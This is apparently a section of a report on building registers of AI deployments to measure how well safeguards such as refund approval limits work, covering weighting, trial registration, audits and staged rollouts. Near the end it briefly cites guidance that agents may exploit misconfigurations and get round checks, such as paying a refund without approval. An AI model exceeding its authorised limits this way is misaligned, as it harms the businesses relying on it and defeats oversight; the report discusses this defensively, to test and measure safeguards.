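| Harm prevented: what would have happened without the safeguard | Experiments, and estimates by people who know the outcome |

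Missing information about which safeguards were active can completely change a result. Suppose a researcher finds 60 news articles, each about a different refund agent that paid a forged claim. Twelve mention an approval limit and the other 48 don't mention one. A survey has found that 60% of all refund agents have a limit. If none of the 48 agents had one, only 20% of the agents in the articles had a limit, which would suggest that limits help prevent these payments. But if 24 of them had a limit that the articles left out, the share rises to 60%, the same as in the survey, and the comparison gives no evidence that limits help.

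If the 48 retailers whose articles don't mention an approval limit had none, the odds of a limit are 12/48 = 0.25 among the failures and 60/40 = 1.5 among all deployments. Agents with a limit then seem to fail only a sixth as often as the others. But journalists may not have asked about limits. If half of those 48 retailers did have one, 36 of the 60 failures (60%) happened despite a limit. That is the same as the share of all deployments with a limit, so the limit appears to make no difference. The researcher can't tell from the articles which case is true, but could if the reporting form included one question about whether an approval limit was active at the time.

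Sidhu and colleagues write that incident reports could help show whether models without certain safeguards are disproportionately involved in harm, but that people disagree about what the reports are for. A regulator that only wants to know which cases to investigate can manage with a short description, but someone comparing safeguards needs the same facts about every case, including those where the safeguard was on and failed.

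Near misses are especially scarce in incident records. Sidhu and colleagues find that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking them. A newspaper is unlikely to report that an approver at an online shop looked at a photograph of a broken television and rejected the claim. In the earlier example, the retailer's own log would contain six such catches for every two wrong payments, and all eight cases are relevant to whether the rule works.

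Even that log would miss fraudsters who never send a claim because they have heard that a person checks large refunds. To count them, the retailer would have to compare its claims with those at similar shops that have no approval rule.

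## How could an AI deployment knowledge base correct for selection on success?

A knowledge base of AI deployments is a shared record of what organisations deployed, which safeguards they used and how the deployments turned out. The quickest way to build one would be to take an existing collection, in which successes are overrepresented, and correct for the missing failures. This can work if the collection includes some failures and someone can estimate how many are missing. Otherwise, organisations need to register their deployments before anyone knows the outcome, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

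### Correcting an existing collection

Suppose 400 retailers run refund agents like the one described earlier, and half of them have an approval rule. A deployment counts as a failure if the agent contributes to a serious incident in its first year. A collection publishes half of the successes and 5% of the failures, whether or not the retailer has the rule.

| | With the rule | Without the rule |
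|---|---|---|
| All successes | 180 | 160 |
| All failures | 20 | 40 |
| Published successes | 90 | 80 |
| Published failures | 1 | 2 |

The true failure rates are 10% with the rule and 20% without it, but in the collection they appear to be 1.1% and 2.4%. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this by counting each published case as 1 divided by its probability of publication. Successes had a one in two chance of publication and failures had a one in 20 chance, so each published success counts as two cases and each published failure counts as 20. The weighted totals are 180 successes and 20 failures with the rule, a 10% failure rate, and 160 successes and 40 failures without it, a 20% failure rate.

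The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson described this kind of weighting in 1952 for surveys in which some people are more likely to be chosen than others. Survey researchers know those chances because they draw the sample themselves, but a showcase isn't a random sample, so its publication probabilities have to be estimated.

A reader who doesn't know the publication rates can still use this collection to compare the odds of failure with and without the rule. Among published cases, the odds are 2/80 without the rule and 1/90 with it, so the odds ratio is 2.25. Among all 400 retailers, the odds are 40/160 and 20/180, which give the same ratio. In both groups, half of the successes and one in 20 failures were published, so the publication rates cancel out of the ratio. Epidemiologists rely on the same property in case-control studies, where they recruit many of the people who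 have a rare disease but only a tiny fraction of those who don't.

A retailer can't judge from an odds ratio alone whether the rule is worth its cost. If 20% of deployments fail without the rule, a ratio of 2.25 means that the rule prevents one failure for every ten retailers that adopt it. If only 2% fail without it, the same ratio means that the rule prevents about one failure for every 90 retailers.

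### When the correction fails

If a collection contains no failures, weighting can't help, because zero failures divided by any publication probability is still zero. The odds ratio can't be calculated either. So neither method works on a showcase that admits only successes, however many it has.

Publication may also depend on the safeguard. Retailers with approvers might be more likely to notice forged claims, so suppose the collection publishes 10% of failures with the rule and still 5% of those without it. There are now two published failures in each group, and the odds ratio falls to 1.125. A reader who weights all failures by 20 will estimate a failure rate of 18% with the rule and 20% without it, and conclude that it hardly matters. In general:

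published odds ratio = true odds ratio × P(publication of a failure without S) / P(publication of a failure with S) × P(publication of a success with S) / P(publication of a success without S)

Here S is the safeguard. Weighting would still work if the reader knew all four probabilities, but the simple odds ratio would be wrong.

The original estimate also rests on three failures. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 25, so the rule could be anything from very harmful to extremely effective. With 20 failures among deployments that had the rule and a 5% chance of publishing each, there is a 36% chance that the collection contains none of them.

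A better repair is to ask some of the retailers that the collection left out. If the platform they use has a list of all 400, an investigator could pick 60 of the 227 unpublished deployments at random and find out what happened. The sample would include about five failures with the rule and ten without it. Each would represent 227/60, or roughly 3.8, unpublished failures, and adding the published failures would give totals close to the true 20 and 40. This method doesn't require guessing publication probabilities, and it bases the estimate on about 18 failures, which is still few but much better than three.

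This requires a list of deployments and cooperation from retailers whose projects may have ended badly a year ago. Some will have deleted their logs, and the employees who ran the agents may have left. It is easier to collect the information as it arises.

### Trial registration in medicine

Medical researchers often used to publish successful trials and leave unsuccessful ones unpublished. To prevent this, they now register trials in a public database before enrolling the first patient. The entry names the treatment, the planned number of patients and the primary outcome, which is the main result the trial will measure. If no results appear, others can see that they are missing. Anyone who compares the published results with the entry can also see whether the researchers replaced a disappointing outcome with a better one.

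Leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication for trials starting from July 2005. A 2007 US law also required results to be posted for many trials, normally within a year of completion.

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) measured the problem in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. They compared the US Food and Drug Administration's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, to what journals had published. The agency's files were unusually complete because drug companies must tell it about all the trials they intend to use in an application for approval.

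| The regulator's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, compared with 51% of trials in the regulator's files. The drugs' average effect was also 32% larger in the journals. Each drug still did better than a placebo when the researchers combined all its trials, so the benefit was real but exaggerated in the journals.

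Weighting would not have corrected this record. The publication rates were 97% for positive trials and 39% for the rest, but a reader who used both to weight the journal articles would still have estimated that 86% of trials were positive. That estimate is too high because the articles misreported the outcomes of the 11 trials in the second column, and weighting can only make up for missing cases. An AI knowledge base would likewise need a way to check what organisations report.

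### How well researchers obeyed

Registration has worked less well than intended. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, examined 323 articles. Fewer than half of the trials had been registered with a clear primary outcome before they ended. Of those, 31% published a different primary outcome from the one they registered.

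Many sponsors of clinical trials did not post their results even when the law required it. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, followed 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors reported results on time for 41% of the trials, and for 64% including late reports.

Registration may still have changed what researchers report. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart disease trials funded by one US agency. Before 2000, when the main public registry opened, 17 of 30 trials (57%) found a significant benefit, compared with two of 25 (8%) afterwards. Better routine care could explain some of the drop, since it leaves new treatments less to improve on. But the drop is large, and researchers' freedom to choose which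 outcome to report after the trial is a plausible reason for many of the earlier successes.

The compliance figures suggest that an AI knowledge base should not rely on organisations to come back and complete their entries. Even an incomplete register has an advantage over a showcase, because anyone can count the entries without results.

### A register of AI deployments

An AI equivalent would open a record when an organisation decides to deploy a system. The organisation would list its safeguards and the versions of its software, then report outcomes on dates fixed in advance. If it switched the system off, the reports would still be due. The retailer's record after a year might look like this, with invented figures:

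| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time of entry | Three weeks before launch |
| Task and possible harm | Paying refunds; the agent could pay forged claims or reject honest ones |
| System | Model name and version; one update, in month 5 |
| Safeguards | Staff approval above $200, active since launch; payment company's fraud check |
| Outcome dates | Months 3, 6 and 12 |
| Exposure | 400 recommended refunds above $200; 20,000 smaller refunds |
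| Incidents | Two wrong payments above $200; five in a sample of smaller refunds |
| How staff looked | Checked every large refund and 500 random smaller ones |
| Near misses | Approvers stopped six wrong refunds; the fraud check would have blocked two of them |
| Status | Still running; approval limit unchanged |
| Independent audit | Not selected this year |

The sample of 500 smaller refunds contained five errors, which suggests about 200 wrong payments among the 20,000, although anything from 65 to 460 is plausible. At $80 each, 200 wrong payments would cost the retailer $16,000, far more than two large refunds. A record that covered only the approval queue would have missed most of this loss.

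Fixed outcome dates help because a safeguard can weaken. Approvers who read every claim closely in the first month may trust the agent by the tenth. Kasneci and Kasneci use "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. They argue that failures may be too rare to correct it. They also warn of "safety drift", in which risk builds up over time and tests at a single moment miss it. A register filled in only at launch would also miss it.

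The entry for safeguards has to be more specific than "human oversight" and should include when each safeguard was active and how much it covered. An approver who spends five minutes on a claim is a different safeguard from one who spends 20 seconds. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping records of changes to an agent's permissions, later design changes and approval procedures so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. A knowledge base needs the same facts about deployments that had no incidents.

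The register also needs a rule for failures that share a cause. If a model update makes 300 retailers accept the same forged receipt, the register should record 300 affected deployments and give them all the same cause number. Researchers could then count all 300 when estimating how many retailers were harmed, but they should not treat them as 300 independent failures when testing whether approval rules work.

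### Keeping secrets

A retailer has good reasons not to publish this record in full. Fraudsters could exploit the fact that nobody reviews refunds below $200, and competitors might learn which model the retailer uses and how many refunds it pays.

The register could keep the full record confidential and publish a less detailed version, which might say "staff approval above a limit of $100 to $500" and give refund numbers as ranges. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point to a similar arrangement in cybersecurity. US public companies must publicly describe how they manage cyber risk, while operators of critical infrastructure report details of incidents and weaknesses to regulators in confidence. For AI, they find that most large companies have no confidential channel beyond existing rules for cyber and other critical incidents.

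Customers' privacy is easier to protect because the register doesn't need their photographs or messages. The retailer can keep those and send counts instead. Sidhu and colleagues note that researchers have found ways to identify people in supposedly anonymised data, which is another reason to collect less.

Liability is harder to address because, as Hoefer warned, a candid account of which safeguards failed could help someone suing the company. Reporting incidents to a separate body, as pilots do, would protect employees from their managers but wouldn't necessarily keep the company's report out of court. In the United States, a 2005 law usually prevents plaintiffs from obtaining information that hospitals prepare for approved patient safety organisations, though the original medical records remain available. A similar law for AI could protect the analysis sent to the register while leaving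 the refund logs open to a court, so an injured customer would lose little.

If the register keeps all details confidential, outside researchers can't check its conclusions. The operator could let approved researchers analyse the full records on its own computers and publish only the totals, as statistical agencies do with tax and health data. This would cost money. Companies would also need to trust the operator, so a vendor of AI safeguards should not run the register.

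### Checking a random sample

Auditors need to verify a random sample of the records, chosen after organisations have submitted their reports. If audits were voluntary, mainly careful organisations would volunteer.

Audits can also correct for differences in how well organisations find their own failures. Suppose retailers with and without an approval rule both report eight wrong payments per 10,000 refunds, so the rule appears useless. Auditors then re-examine random refunds at a random sample of retailers. They find that retailers with the rule had reported 80% of their wrong payments, while those without it had reported 40%. The corrected rates are 10 wrong payments per 10,000 refunds with the rule and 20 without it. This is inverse-probability weighting again, but with probabilities that the auditors measured instead of assuming.

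Thorough checking takes a lot of staff time. At ten minutes per refund, the retailer's 900 checks would take 150 hours a year. A large retailer that saves $300,000 in staff time can afford this, but a shop with two employees can't. The register's operators could ask every organisation for a short record of its system, the safeguards, the amount of use and whether the system is still running, and pay for full checks at a random sample of organisations. A shop would then spend perhaps an hour a year on the record, unless it was selected for a full check.

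A modest register could detect large effects. In the example with failure rates of 10% and 20%, complete records of about 200 deployments in each group would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. For rates of 0.1% and 1%, the same chance would require a little over 1,000 deployments in each group. A platform with thousands of shops could assemble that many, though no single retailer could.

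### Introducing a safeguard in stages

Even complete records can't separate a rule's effect from the differences, described earlier, between retailers that choose it and those that don't. Introducing the rule in stages, in random order, avoids much of this problem. Suppose a platform plans to add an approval rule at 40 shops that use the same refund agent. It can't train all the approvers at once, so it divides the shops into four groups of ten and draws lots to decide the order in which they start. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. The table shows wrong payments per 1,000 large refunds, ignoring random variation, with an asterisk where the rule is in force.

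| Group | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10* | 5* | 5* | 5* |
| B | 20 | 20 | 5* | 5* | 5* |
| C | 20 | 20 | 10 | 5* | 5* |
| D | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5* |

Group B introduces the rule in quarter 3, and its wrong payments fall by three-quarters. In the same quarter, wrong payments in groups C and D fall from 20 to 10 without the rule, because the agent's developer releases a better model. A manager who saw only group B would wrongly attribute its whole drop to the rule. Comparing the groups within each quarter shows that the rule halves wrong payments, both before and after the update.

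If each shop handles 100 large refunds a quarter, combining the comparisons from quarters 2 to 4 gives almost a 90% chance of detecting an effect this large. The chance is somewhat lower if wrong payments are concentrated in a few shops. As calculated earlier, a single retailer would have needed nearly eight years to run its own trial, while the platform gets a result in little more than one year. By quarter 5, every shop has the rule, so no comparison group remains.

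Shops should not choose their own place in the order. Those that had just suffered a wave of fraud would want to go first, and their losses would probably have fallen anyway. Fraudsters can also move from shops with approvers to shops without them. Wrong payments would then rise in the comparison group, and the rule would appear to prevent fraud that it had only displaced. Each time another group of shops adds approvers, the platform could check whether fraud rises at the shops still without them.

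When staff or money limit how fast a safeguard that probably works can spread, someone has to wait anyway, and drawing lots is a fair way to decide who. When everyone could have it immediately and the possible harm is severe, the platform should introduce it everywhere and accept weaker evidence.

Organisations already introduce safeguards at different times without planning an experiment. A register that recorded the dates would let researchers make similar comparisons afterwards, though with less confidence because the order isn't random.

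### What already exists

A knowledge base could take some of its fields from existing work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* describes a repository that classifies mitigations, a broader term that includes safeguards, by who should carry them out, when, and which risk they address. It contains 2,206 mitigations from 47 frameworks. To build it, the team screened over 12,000 records and asked 104 experts for more. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version with 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks and reports that these frameworks used inconsistent terminology.

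The repository could supply names for the safeguards field, so that one retailer's "manual sign-off" and another's "human approval" end up in the same category. It covers proposed mitigations but, according to its website, doesn't show which ones organisations use or how well they work. It also left out documents about a single sector, so a register of refund agents would probably need to add some checks.

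The same team proposes PRIMER, a standard for describing mitigations consistently. If companies adopted it, readers could more easily compare their safeguards, which most showcases describe more vaguely than anything else. Calculating a harm rate would still require linking these descriptions to data on exposure and outcomes.

For incidents, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* provides 13 types of harm, such as physical and financial harm, and five levels of severity. A register could use these, but it would need to change the lowest level, "negligible", which also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. The retailer's record has to distinguish "we checked 500 refunds and found no harm" from "nobody checked".

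The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, has 29 criteria for describing an AI incident, its context and the system involved. Sidhu and colleagues note that the OECD intends it as a benchmark across countries and sectors, and that it defines an incident as an event in which harm has happened. The framework is a good source of questions about failures, but people fill it in only after an incident, so it leaves out deployments that run smoothly.

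The US guidance of October 2026 is stronger on near misses. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to set criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, in addition to the logs and investigations described earlier. These practices may also apply to organisations that deploy highly capable agents. The agencies say a control incident could involve, for example, unauthorised financial transactions, so it could count as one if the refund agent found a way to pay $900 without approval. The retailer's most common failure would not count, because an agent that recommends a $900 refund on the basis of a forged photograph is still acting within its task.

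The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to recording which safeguards organisations adopt. Saeri, Graham and colleagues explain that it requires an organisation to list every control with a written reason for including or excluding it. Organisations make this list whether or not anything goes wrong, and it includes safeguards they rejected, which success stories hardly ever mention.

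| Existing source | Fields it could help fill | Where it starts |
|---|---|---|
| MIT repository | Names of safeguards, risks they address | Published proposals |
| PRIMER | Consistent descriptions of safeguards | A mitigation |
| MIT harm taxonomy | Type and severity of harm | A reported incident |
| OECD framework | Facts about the incident, harm and system | An incident |
| US guidance | Near misses, evidence, changes before restarting | Mainly training and testing of agents |
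| ISO/IEC 42001 | Safeguards adopted and rejected, with reasons | An organisation's list of controls |

None of these starts with a list of deployments and follows them all. A new register would mainly have to add that list, the amount of use and the fixed outcome dates. US agencies also regard some related work as unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists areas for future work that include evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users.

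### Getting organisations to take part

Voluntary reporting has a poor record so far. Saeri, Graham and colleagues studied public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. They estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 don't publicly acknowledge any AI risk. Among the top 100, 71 reported some mitigation but rarely connected it to a particular risk. The researchers also emailed companies to ask for corrections or missing documents, and 16 of the 173 that received the message replied.

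The Hiroshima AI Process, an international scheme for voluntary reports on AI risk management, received 24 reports in its first round. Reviewers found the answers general, inconsistent in scope and hard to compare or verify. A revised form from May 2026 has more structured questions, but Saeri, Graham and colleagues say it still has no question about which mitigation addresses which risk.

Low participation would bring back selection on success. A retailer that expects trouble has little reason to register, so a voluntary register could end up containing mostly successes. Recruiting more volunteers doesn't solve this. A random sample with a high response rate would be far more useful, even if it were much smaller. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 organisations volunteer and 10% of their deployments fail. The failure rate among all 50,000 could be anywhere from 1% to 91%, depending on the organisations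 that stayed out. If the register's operators instead pick 500 organisations at random and persuade 400 to answer, and again 10% fail, the rate in the sample must lie between 8% and 28%, plus some uncertainty from sampling.

Platforms could achieve high participation by making the short record part of setting up an AI agent, and they could fill in the model version and number of tasks automatically. Hospitals and government departments could require a record from suppliers. Insurers also have an interest, since Hoefer expects incident reports to help them judge which controls reduce risk. An insurer could offer a lower premium for registering, provided it didn't raise the premium of anyone who honestly reported a near miss.

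A legal duty to report would be the strongest correction. Saeri, Graham and colleagues compare AI reporting with climate reporting, which began with inconsistent voluntary statements and later acquired common standards. They cite a study which found that British listed companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after reporting became mandatory. This suggests that a duty to report can change behaviour, but emissions are easier to calculate from fuel and electricity use than forged refunds are to find. Poor compliance with medical rules also suggests that someone must enforce the duty. GovAI recommends specifying which data frontier AI developers must preserve. A register would need a similar rule, because logs might otherwise be deleted before auditors could examine them.

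The register should probably start with one kind of deployment on one platform, such as refund agents or AI-written clinical notes. In both cases the population is known, which positive deviance also requires, and errors are common enough to produce results within a year. If shops on a single platform won't report honestly, a global register is unlikely to get honest reports either.

### When the models change

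Evidence about an AI safeguard can go out of date before anyone publishes it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues argue that AI systems change too fast for anyone to predict future harm from the frequency and severity of past incidents alone. A trial that ends in March may have tested a model that the developer withdraws in June.

A safeguard may keep preventing a similar share of harm even when the harm rate changes. In the staggered example, a new model halved the number of wrong payments, but the approval rule still prevented half of those that remained. If a register found reductions of 55%, 50% and 52% under three successive models, a retailer could expect a similar reduction under the fourth. If it found 60%, 40% and 20%, the rule would be becoming less effective, perhaps because the remaining forgeries were too good for approvers to spot. Recording the model version with each outcome makes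 this comparison possible. The register should also publish results every quarter, without waiting for each deployment to finish.

Evidence about safeguards that work outside the model should stay valid for longer. Software that blocks any refund larger than the original payment does the same calculation whichever model recommends the refund. But NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities, so a more capable agent might get round a check that stopped its predecessor. After each major update, the retailer could spend a day in a test copy of its payment system trying to make the new agent exceed its limit, and slip a few new forgeries into the approvers' queue. It would then add the results to the record under the new version.
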